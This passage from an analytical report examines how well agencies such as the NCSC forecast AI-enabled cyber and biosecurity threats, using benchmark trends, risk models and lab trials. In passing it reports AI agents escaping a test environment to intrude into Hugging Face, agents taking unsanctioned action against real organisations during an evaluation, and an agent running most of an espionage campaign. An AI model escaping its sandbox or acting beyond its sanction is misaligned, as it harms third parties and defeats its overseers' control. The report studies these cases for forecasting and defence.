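The first row was a sensible priority for 2024, when chatbots could write convincing emails but were poor at hacking. In AISI's tests, the leading models still failed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025. The last row became outdated sooner. In September 2025, within the forecast period, Anthropic detected a campaign in which an AI agent helped intruders move through victims' networks. Three months after the period ended, Mythos Preview did the same kind of work without human help on The Last Ones.

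The NCSC was also partly wrong about what would hold attackers back. It expected sophisticated attacks to require large amounts of good data for training AI, which only well-resourced groups would have. The attackers in Anthropic's case used a commercial model instead, though they did appear to be state-sponsored, so the NCSC was right about who would be first. It had also said there was a realistic possibility that these barriers would matter less over time, as better models spread.

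In all these judgements, the NCSC assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system that transforms society, such as one that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and AISI dates its faster cyber trend from their arrival. They probably don't meet the NCSC's definition, but they changed the AI capabilities that mattered to this forecast. If the forecast had failed badly, the NCSC could have blamed a breakthrough, and critics could have disputed whether one had occurred.

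### The May 2025 assessment

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* moved the emphasis from deception to software flaws. The table compares its most useful judgements with the evidence available by early December 2026.

| Judgement to 2027 | Probability | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The most significant development is AI help in finding and exploiting software flaws | Highly likely | Well supported |
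| AI improves existing methods of attack and does not create new kinds | Highly likely | Holding in reported attacks |
| A gap opens between organisations that keep pace and a large, more vulnerable group | Almost certain | The NCSC says the gap is widening |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Has not happened |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Depends on the reading |
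| A technical surprise | Likely | Happened, on most readings |

Forecasts that AI would help find software flaws have held up most clearly. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the British government used leading AI models to search its own code for vulnerabilities and found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK. By November 2026, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne was warning that attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale once unimaginable. However, DROMOS is evidence of what defenders can do, and Horne was warning of a risk rather than reporting a number of attacks.

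The judgement about new kinds of attack has held in the incidents the NCSC has seen. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents among large organisations began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and misuse of genuine accounts. But both Astra models did original security research on Zero Energy, something AISI had not seen in its earlier tests, so the judgement is less likely to hold for 2027 than it was for 2025.

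The time between a flaw's announcement and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC also expected it to shrink further. Its latest advice is to fix vulnerabilities within hours, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. This advice fits the forecast but doesn't measure how fast attackers act.

The NCSC's warning that technical surprise was likely should have affected how people read the rest of its assessment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 65% chance of a surprise, and that fully automated attacks had a 40% chance with a surprise and 10% without one. The overall chance of such attacks would be 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.10, or about 30%, which the NCSC would call unlikely. After a surprise, the chance would be 40%, which it would call a realistic possibility. A reader who accepted in 2025 that a surprise was likely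 and fully automated attacks were unlikely should therefore have raised their estimate for the attacks after Mythos Preview. The warning was good advice, but it could hardly have been wrong, because the NCSC never defined a surprise.

### Has anyone carried out a fully automated attack?

In May 2025, the NCSC judged that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers would need to stay involved. This forecast faced its first serious test four months later.

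In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each operation.

That was a remarkable degree of automation for 2025, but people still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also made mistakes that would have misled an unsupervised attacker, such as claiming to have login details that did not work. Anthropic called such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

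The case supports the NCSC's wording, which predicted people and machines working together in almost exactly this way. But anyone who took "unlikely" to mean that people would still do most of the work would have been badly wrong. The evidence comes from one company, which did not name the victims. Outsiders can't check the 80–90% estimate, and it is unclear what counts as a unit of work.

Later cases are harder to grade. AISI disclosed that during a cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. No hostile group had ordered it. The NCSC's forecast was about skilled attackers who use AI, and it is unclear from the wording whether an attack without a human attacker counts.

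In late November 2026 an AI-assisted attack disabled several online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Millions of people could not manage their benefits online for days, and by early December the government had not named the attacker, according to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026). The Jakarta Post reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. These attacks show that AI now plays some part in serious incidents, but the reports don't explain how much of the work AI did. "AI-assisted" could mean that an agent ran most of the operation or that a person asked a chatbot for help with some code.

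Whether the NCSC's judgement has failed depends on what "development" means:

| What the judgement might rule out | Relevant evidence | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers run a whole advanced attack on a real target without human help | Anthropic's case needed people; the reports on the government attacks don't give the degree of automation | Not contradicted by these cases |
| An AI system exists that can carry out a whole advanced attack by itself | The Last Ones and Zero Energy, both starting inside the network | Close to failing |
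| AI does most of the work in a real attack | Anthropic's case | Already happened, but the NCSC did not rule it out |

"End-to-end" and "advanced" are also hard to judge. A model that starts inside a network has not done the first part of an attack, so its attack is not clearly end-to-end. The espionage group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, so some experts would not call its methods advanced, although the automation was new. The deadline is unclear too, since "to 2027" could mean the end of 2026 or the end of 2027. The later date would allow another year for the forecast to be proved wrong, and models like GPT-6.2 Astra will be available throughout that year.

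### The November 2026 forecasts

The NCSC published its latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), alongside its annual review on 3 November. Both look ahead to 2028. The review's summary of the outlook in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

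The most specific forecast is that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's data or systems until the victim pays. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, both give the NCSC's term as "highly likely", but techUK's summary gives it as "likely". On the yardstick, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "likely" means 55–75%, so anyone scoring the forecast needs the exact term from the NCSC's own text.

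Another forecast may already have come true. The NCSC told Britain to expect an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. Less than four weeks later, attackers disabled the benefits services with help from AI. Britain classes government as a critical infrastructure sector, so the attack could count on a loose reading of "AI-powered", but a stricter reading would depend on what the AI did.

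The number of attacks also makes this forecast easy to fulfil if "AI-powered" is defined loosely, so its probability depends mainly on that definition. UK critical infrastructure faced 200 attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. At that rate there would be 960 in two years. If one in a thousand were AI-powered, independently of the others, there would be a 62% chance of at least one AI-powered attack. If one in a hundred were, at least one would be nearly certain.

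Horne's warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents can't be scored as it stands. A reasonable test would be whether the annual number of nationally significant incidents exceeds 204, the NCSC's highest recent count. The latest count is 80, so it would have to rise to more than 2.5 times that level. A smaller rise could still be serious, but Britain would have already experienced a year with as many incidents.

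### Forecasts still open

These forecasts can be checked over the next two years, although some need a stricter definition first. Horne made the software forecast in a June 2026 speech, which RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises.

| Forecast | Made | Probability | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "to 2027" | May 2025 | 65–75% | End of 2026 and end of 2027 |
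| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | June 2026 | 55–75% | End of 2027 and end of 2028 |
| AI-powered malware features in ransomware against UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | November 2026 | 80–90% | End of 2027 and end of 2028 |
| AI-powered attack on UK critical infrastructure within two years | November 2026 | None given | 3 November 2028 |
| Unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months" | November 2026 | None given | NCSC annual review, autumn 2027 |
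| Open-weight models match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027 | December 2026 | None given | End of 2027 |

("By 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year. A forecast that has come true by the first date is right on either reading.)

The ransomware forecast is the hardest to settle, despite its high probability. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and investigators may be unable to tell whether AI helped write a piece of malware. If the NCSC counted only malware that uses an AI model while it runs, the forecast would be easier to settle but much less likely to come true.

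The forecast about open-weight models is the easiest to test. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

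AISI warned, however, that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Astra models have since made another jump. AISI could settle the question by running the best open-weight model on Zero Energy in late 2027. It would need to keep the original version of the range, because the next version will remove the accidental head start.

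## Why are AI-enabled threats harder to forecast than capabilities?

A capability forecast is about what a model can do in a test. A threat forecast also has to cover who gets hold of the model, what they do with it, how well their targets are protected and whether anyone finds out. Each adds uncertainty, and the forecast itself may change how attackers and defenders behave.

### The chain from a model to a recorded attack

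An AI capability causes harm only if a model has it, hostile actors get access to that model and decide to use it, and their targets' defences fail. An attack then appears in statistics only if someone detects it and establishes that AI played a part.

The table uses invented numbers to estimate how many serious AI-enabled attacks a country will record next year. For each link, the forecaster is 80% confident that the true value lies between half and twice the central estimate.

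| Link | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: months of the year when a capable model exists | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Access: hostile groups that can use it | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Adoption: attacks per group per month | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Defences: share of attacks that do serious damage | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Detection: share of those that investigators find and attribute to AI | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
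| **Recorded attacks (product of the rows above)** | **0.06** | **2** | **64** |

The high result is about a thousand times the low one. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the 80% range for the result is narrower:

combined factor = 2^√5 ≈ 4.7 in either direction

That gives 0.4 to 9.4 recorded attacks, a 22-fold range, compared with a fourfold range for the capability alone. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate was two attacks a year would see none in about one year in seven, by chance.

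*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds risk models from the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and the damage they do. In its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts first estimate each factor without AI, then estimate how it would change if a model reached a given benchmark score. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure.

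Experts find it hard to quantify how a model's benchmark score translates into real attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study, asked twenty specialists to estimate how results on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest tasks, would affect a criminal group's chance of success with malware. They put the chance at 25% without AI and thought the models of early 2025 might add 5–10%. They expected a much larger effect from a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The best Cybench score reached 82% by the end of that year, so models quickly reached the range where the experts expected the largest effect, but the higher score doesn't show whether criminals succeeded more often.

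It is also unclear how finely a forecaster should divide the chain. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* cites research from the 1980s and 1990s in which people made better estimates when they broke a quantity into parts, but concedes that this may not apply to AI risk. It argues more convincingly that a detailed model shows which link contributes most to the risk, and therefore where a safeguard would help most.

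### Why the links are not independent

A forecaster who underestimates a model will probably underestimate several links at once, because a better model attracts more users and defeats more defences. If the errors in each pair of links have a correlation of 0.3, the 80% range in the example widens from 0.4–9.4 to about 0.2–20. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it widens to the full 0.06–64.

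The chances of success at each stage of an attack are also linked. Suppose half of all targets are well defended, giving an attacker a 10% chance of getting through each stage, and half are weakly defended, giving a 90% chance. The average is 50% per stage, so treating three stages as independent gives a 12.5% chance of getting through all of them. The true figure is 36.5%, because an attacker who gets through the first stage has probably found a weak target. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* therefore uses expert estimates of the chance of success at each stage given that the previous one succeeded.

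Some of the factors that link AI capabilities to threats offset each other. When a model is alarmingly good at hacking, its developer may restrict access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so greater capability can temporarily reduce access. Forecasters will miss this effect if they only widen the range of each estimate.

### Few cases, reported late

In November 2026 Google's threat intelligence team reported its first case of attackers using AI to find and exploit software flaws with no human directing each step, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The system automated important parts of an attack, but that falls short of the fully automated, end-to-end attack the NCSC had called unlikely.

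A first case is weak evidence of how often a threat occurs. If exactly one event occurs in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one event in 40 years to more than five a year. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) also reports that Google's case was discovered only because of an exposed server. Other groups may run similar systems without leaving a server exposed.

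Reports also come out late. Google's report covered July to September and came out on 16 November, so the events in it were between six weeks and four and a half months old. Markovic describes a November FBI alert about activity that had been going on since August. On AISI's February trend, models' cyber time horizon would nearly double in four and a half months.

The delay before attacks become public can hide a trend. Suppose ten attacks happen every quarter, and half become public within three months. The count for the latest quarter will then be only five, which looks like a fall by half. If the true number had doubled to 20, the count would be ten, and the rate of attacks would seem unchanged.

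Even when a victim reports an attack promptly, it may take longer to find out that AI was responsible. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI says it traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. OpenAI had detailed records of its agents' actions, but an investigator with only the traces left on a victim's network will often be unable to tell an AI agent from a person with good software.

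### Attackers adapt, and defenders have the same models

The tasks in a benchmark don't change when a model improves, but attackers respond to defences. Suppose a group has three ways into a network, with success rates of 12%, 10% and 9%. Closing the best one cuts the risk from 12% to 10%, because the group switches to the second best. A forecaster who assumed the group would keep trying the closed route would predict a risk of zero.

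Attackers and defenders adapt at different speeds. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. But defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help fight off OpenAI's agents, and Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws.

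Better models can make one organisation safer and another more vulnerable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. In a hypothetical case, attackers need 10 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and companies need 14 days to fix it, so companies are exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, a company that uses AI to fix the flaw in one day is no longer exposed, while a company that still needs 14 days is exposed for 12. The overall effect depends on how many companies are in each group, which no benchmark measures.

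### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Forecasts of threats can be self-defeating. Unlike a weather forecast, a warning about cyber attacks can affect what it predicts, because it can lead people to improve their defences. If enough of them do, the attacks don't happen and the warning looks wrong.

Suppose the chance of a major attack next year is 60% if nobody issues a warning, and that stronger warnings prompt more protection, so that

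chance of attack = 0.6 − 0.5 × published forecast

If an agency publishes its starting estimate of 60%, the chance of an attack falls to 30%, so the forecast is twice the actual chance. The only accurate forecast is 40%, because publishing 40% makes the chance 40%. But an agency that cares more about preventing attacks than about its accuracy record would do better to publish 100%, which would reduce the chance to 10%. People would soon learn to discount that agency's warnings.

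The NCSC avoids part of the problem by stating a condition. In its May 2025 assessment, it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". If operators improve their defences, the condition isn't met and nobody can score the judgement. It then doesn't count as a false alarm, but it also adds nothing to the NCSC's track record.

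Official warnings ask people to act. After AISI's Zero Energy result in December 2026, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, Help Net Security reports. The effect of such advice is unknown. Nationally significant incidents in Britain fell sharply in the year to August 2026, after repeated warnings, but the counts can't show whether the warnings contributed.

### Companies with an interest in alarm

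Much of the evidence about AI-enabled attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them. When Google reported its first case, it also introduced Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses AI to find and fix weaknesses. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence team, warned that organisations relying on manual effort risked falling behind. AI developers also benefit when people believe their models are powerful.

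Company claims can end up in official advice. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* attributes to Anthropic the claim that Mythos Preview can exploit unknown flaws, but in the next paragraph states as fact that the model has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Anyone who treats the company and the agency as separate sources may be counting the same evidence twice.

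A warning can be true even if its source benefits from alarm. AISI, which sells nothing, found in its own tests that Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than earlier models. Companies can also have an incentive to play down threats. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, which gives the company a reason to present its agents' behaviour favourably. OpenAI rejects the allegations and points out that it has published independent reports on the incident as well as its own.

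### How far open-weight models lag behind

The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones is easier to forecast than attacks, because estimating it means comparing two measured abilities, with no attackers or victims involved. Epoch AI has estimated this delay several times, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers it in detail for hacking ability. A month earlier, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, gave his own estimate, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

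| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General (ECI) | 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General (ECI) | 4 months |
| Strait, June 2026 | Not specified | 5–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

All the estimates of the lag are between three and ten months, which is much narrower than the range for the number of attacks. The lag seems to be longer for hacking than for general ability. AISI's figures suggest it shrank between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's latest estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range and doesn't confirm a further fall.

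The lag depends on the test. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, but on the cyber ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show no lag on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known software flaws. The model scored 84.5%, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

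Open models do worse on the hardest tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models.

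Public benchmarks may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance and make the gap look larger than it is.

A lag measured by looking back can also be shorter than the time needed to catch up. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, a score that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4, about eight points more than Kimi K2.6. At the leading models' average pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months.

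Strait's estimate implies that an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between September and November. Epoch AI's October estimate suggests that none had done so by then. Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking, on par with closed models from six to seven months earlier. If Epoch AI counts back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, those closed models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview.

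### What the lag means for attackers' access

Once a model's parameters are public, its developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI found that the safeguards built into recent open-weight models hardly hindered its tests. Price isn't much of a barrier either. A long run on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. The lag therefore gives a rough date by which anyone with modest funds could have today's best capabilities without supervision.

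Attackers may get access sooner. The espionage group that Anthropic reported in 2025 used Claude, a closed commercial model. Attackers could also steal a legitimate customer's account.

Unsupervised access may also come later than the lag suggests, because developers decide when to publish. Z.ai initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and postponed releasing its parameters to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If other developers also wait because of warnings about open models, forecasts based on past lags will predict this access too early.

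Criminals with access to a model still need a harness, targets and a way to profit to use it well. Some are clearly experimenting. Axios reports that researchers found open-source AI agents took part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. But a forecaster can't tell from the lag whether ten groups or a thousand will do the same.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Only organisations that use that time benefit, and the best restricted models are available mainly to vetted companies and agencies.

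### Biology: a test score that came early

Biology has fewer known attacks to learn from than hacking, so researchers rely more on expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities.

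The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030. A later check with the research organisation SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey.

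The forecast for the capability was therefore off by more than five years. Taken literally, the experts' answers also imply that o3's result should have raised their risk estimates fivefold. But when the institute ran another survey after that result, the median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the second survey had a different group of respondents and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. It still suggests that when a model passes the test, people don't raise their risk estimates as much as they said they would.

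The median expert also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Forecasting the risk in 2028 therefore also requires predicting whether governments and companies will take these steps.

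### What happened in the laboratory

A model's high score on a written test doesn't show that it can help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such help, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks representing steps in making a virus, using harmless materials. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without some of their usual safeguards.

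The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and one more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

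Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, although this difference also narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues added a combined analysis and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

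The trial was too small for an outcome this rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The uplift is therefore uncertain, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that it is zero.

Beginners may also have been unable to get the best answers from the models or to recognise wrong ones. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The virology test used questions written by experts, so it didn't measure how well a beginner can ask for help.

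Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters had predicted before the results were available:

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

(The forecasts are medians.)

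Forecasters had underestimated the models' score on the virology test, but they overestimated how much the models would help beginners. The virologists, of whom there were only 17, knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts of this help, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Superforecasters made the most accurate ones, although they had done worse than AI experts at predicting benchmark scores.

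The trial's result barely changed estimates of epidemic risk. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected a repeat of the trial with 2026 models to find a 7% success rate in the AI group. If it instead found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%.

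Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants received the materials and a working laboratory, which made their task easier than a real attempt would be. But the models they used are now several generations old, and people with some training might benefit much more from newer ones.

### Is the volume of attacks easier to forecast?

One response to this uncertainty is to concentrate on forecasting the volume of attacks, on the view that most harm will come from familiar methods used more often. Hultquist said that attackers were mostly exploiting known weaknesses faster and at a larger scale, and the NCSC has made a similar judgement. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters", which would let each attempt more attacks.

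Large counts vary less by chance, in percentage terms, than small ones. If the NCSC's true average is 1,800 reports a year, chance alone will usually move the count by less than 5%. If the true average is two, any count from zero to five would be unremarkable. Forecasters can also extrapolate from the history of familiar attacks, which they can't do for a new kind of attack.

Chance is only a small part of the uncertainty. The number of nationally significant cyber incidents in Britain went from 89 to 204 and then to 80 in consecutive years, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of more than two both times. Forecasting a further rise would have been even less accurate in the second year.

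When a few attacks cause most of the damage, a forecaster could predict the number of attacks accurately and still miss most of the damage. A thousand attacks that cost $1 million each do a tenth of the damage of a single $10 billion attack. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a survey of experts on worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. According to the survey, if AI that could create worms became widely available, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 would roughly triple, and expected annual damage would rise two- to fivefold. These figures are very uncertain because the survey was small and the underlying evidence is fragmentary.

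## How can a one-year forecast be made and used when it may be wrong?

A usable one-year forecast includes a range of outcomes with probabilities and a description of what evidence would change it. The central estimate will often be wrong by a factor of two or more, so anyone acting on the forecast should also compare the consequences of preparing too much and too little.

### A question about December 2027

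Costa argues that a dated forecast is a claim about one version of a measurement system. A question about METR's time horizon should therefore specify the task suite and scoring rules as well as the date:

"By 31 December 2027, will METR have published a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for any AI model, on the task suite from its November 2026 update, counting cheating as failure?"

The 160-hour threshold equals four working weeks, and a published lower bound at or above it also counts. If METR replaces the suite, the answer is yes when a model's horizon is at least four times GPT-6 Astra's, both measured on the new suite. This rule avoids comparing hours from two different tests, but it is imperfect because a new suite can widen the ratios between models' horizons.

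The starting value is about 40 hours, the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026. METR needs time to test each model, so the last one to count will probably come out around the end of October 2027, some 425 days after Astra:

horizon in hours = 40 × 2^(425 / doubling time in days)

The table applies this to four growth rates from METR's data and two possible breaks in the trend. The weights are judgements.

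| Doubling time | Basis | Weight | Projected horizon | Chance of at least 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | Sharp slowdown | 10% | 90 hours | 22% |
| 207 days | Return to METR's original trend | 15% | 170 hours | 52% |
| 131 days | Fit to models from 2023 onwards | 30% | 380 hours | 87% |
| 110 days | METR's November 2026 update | 30% | 580 hours | 95% |
| 89 days | Fit to models from 2024 onwards | 10% | 1,100 hours | 99% |
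| 55 days | AI speeds up AI research sharply | 5% | 8,500 hours | nearly 100% |

The last column allows for errors in both the starting value and METR's eventual measurement. If the errors are independent and each value has an 80% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, the combined factor is 2^√2, or about 2.7 in either direction.

The weighted average of the last column is 80%. The full distribution has a median of about 410 hours and an 80% interval from 95 to 1,800 hours (just over two working weeks to roughly a working year). The 131-day and 110-day rates get most of the weight because the first came close to the November 2026 result and the second is METR's most recent estimate. The forecast depends heavily on these weights, since someone who trusted only the 207-day rate would put the chance of 160 hours at 52%.

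### Allowing for a measurement ceiling

A model could have a 160-hour horizon without METR being able to show it. METR's previous suite became unreliable above 16 hours, and 160-hour tasks are expensive to calibrate because a single timed attempt takes a person a month.

Suppose there is a 75% chance that METR publishes a high enough figure if a model has the ability. The chance that the question resolves as yes is then 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Someone entering a forecasting tournament should answer 60%, but a company planning its defences should use the 80% chance that a model has the ability, because a model can be dangerous whether or not anyone has measured it.

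### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

A forecaster who decides what results mean only after seeing them can reconcile almost any result with the forecast. A sensible review date for this question is 30 June 2027. The newest model METR has measured by then will probably date from around the end of April. At the 207-day rate, that model would have a horizon of 89 hours, and at the 110-day rate, 182 hours.

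| Observation by 30 June 2027 | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| METR's longest published horizon is 80 hours | Raise the combined weight of the two slowest rates from 25% to 36% |
| METR says it can't measure beyond 100 hours | Cut the chance of publication from 75% to 40%, which lowers the answer from 60% to 32% |
| Several leading developers stop training new models for three months | Raise the weight of the 365-day rate to at least 30% |

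The change in the first row comes from Bayes' rule. The forecaster multiplies each growth rate's weight by the probability of the observed result under that rate, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The weights change only modestly because a single measurement with a 2.7-fold error can't clearly distinguish between the growth rates. The other two changes are judgements, but writing them down beforehand makes it harder to ignore evidence against the forecast.

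### How the pace sets the testing interval

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities at intervals, and a model that passes one test may be well over the limit by the next. A developer can estimate the growth between tests by using the testing interval as the elapsed time in the doubling-time formula. If a measured ability doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. The warning threshold therefore has to be at or below 1/2.8 of the dangerous level. A developer that considers a 100-hour cyber horizon dangerous should set the threshold at about 35 hours.

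| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months | Tests every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 5 months | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

If progress is faster than assumed, the margin is too small. Suppose a model scores just under the 35-hour alarm and the doubling time is really three months. After six months the horizon is about 140 hours, well past the dangerous level. If the doubling time is really seven months, the alarm goes off more than ten months before the horizon reaches that level, and the developer may restrict a useful product earlier than necessary.

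Even a margin of 2.8 leaves no time to respond. If new safeguards take two months to install, the developer needs a margin of 4 to cover eight months of growth. If testers also underestimate the model's horizon by a third, the margin has to be 6.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but new models can bring sudden jumps, as Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to do. Developers therefore need to test each major new model as well as testing on a regular schedule.

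### The EU's forecasting duty

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to forecast capabilities. The Code is a voluntary way for them to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

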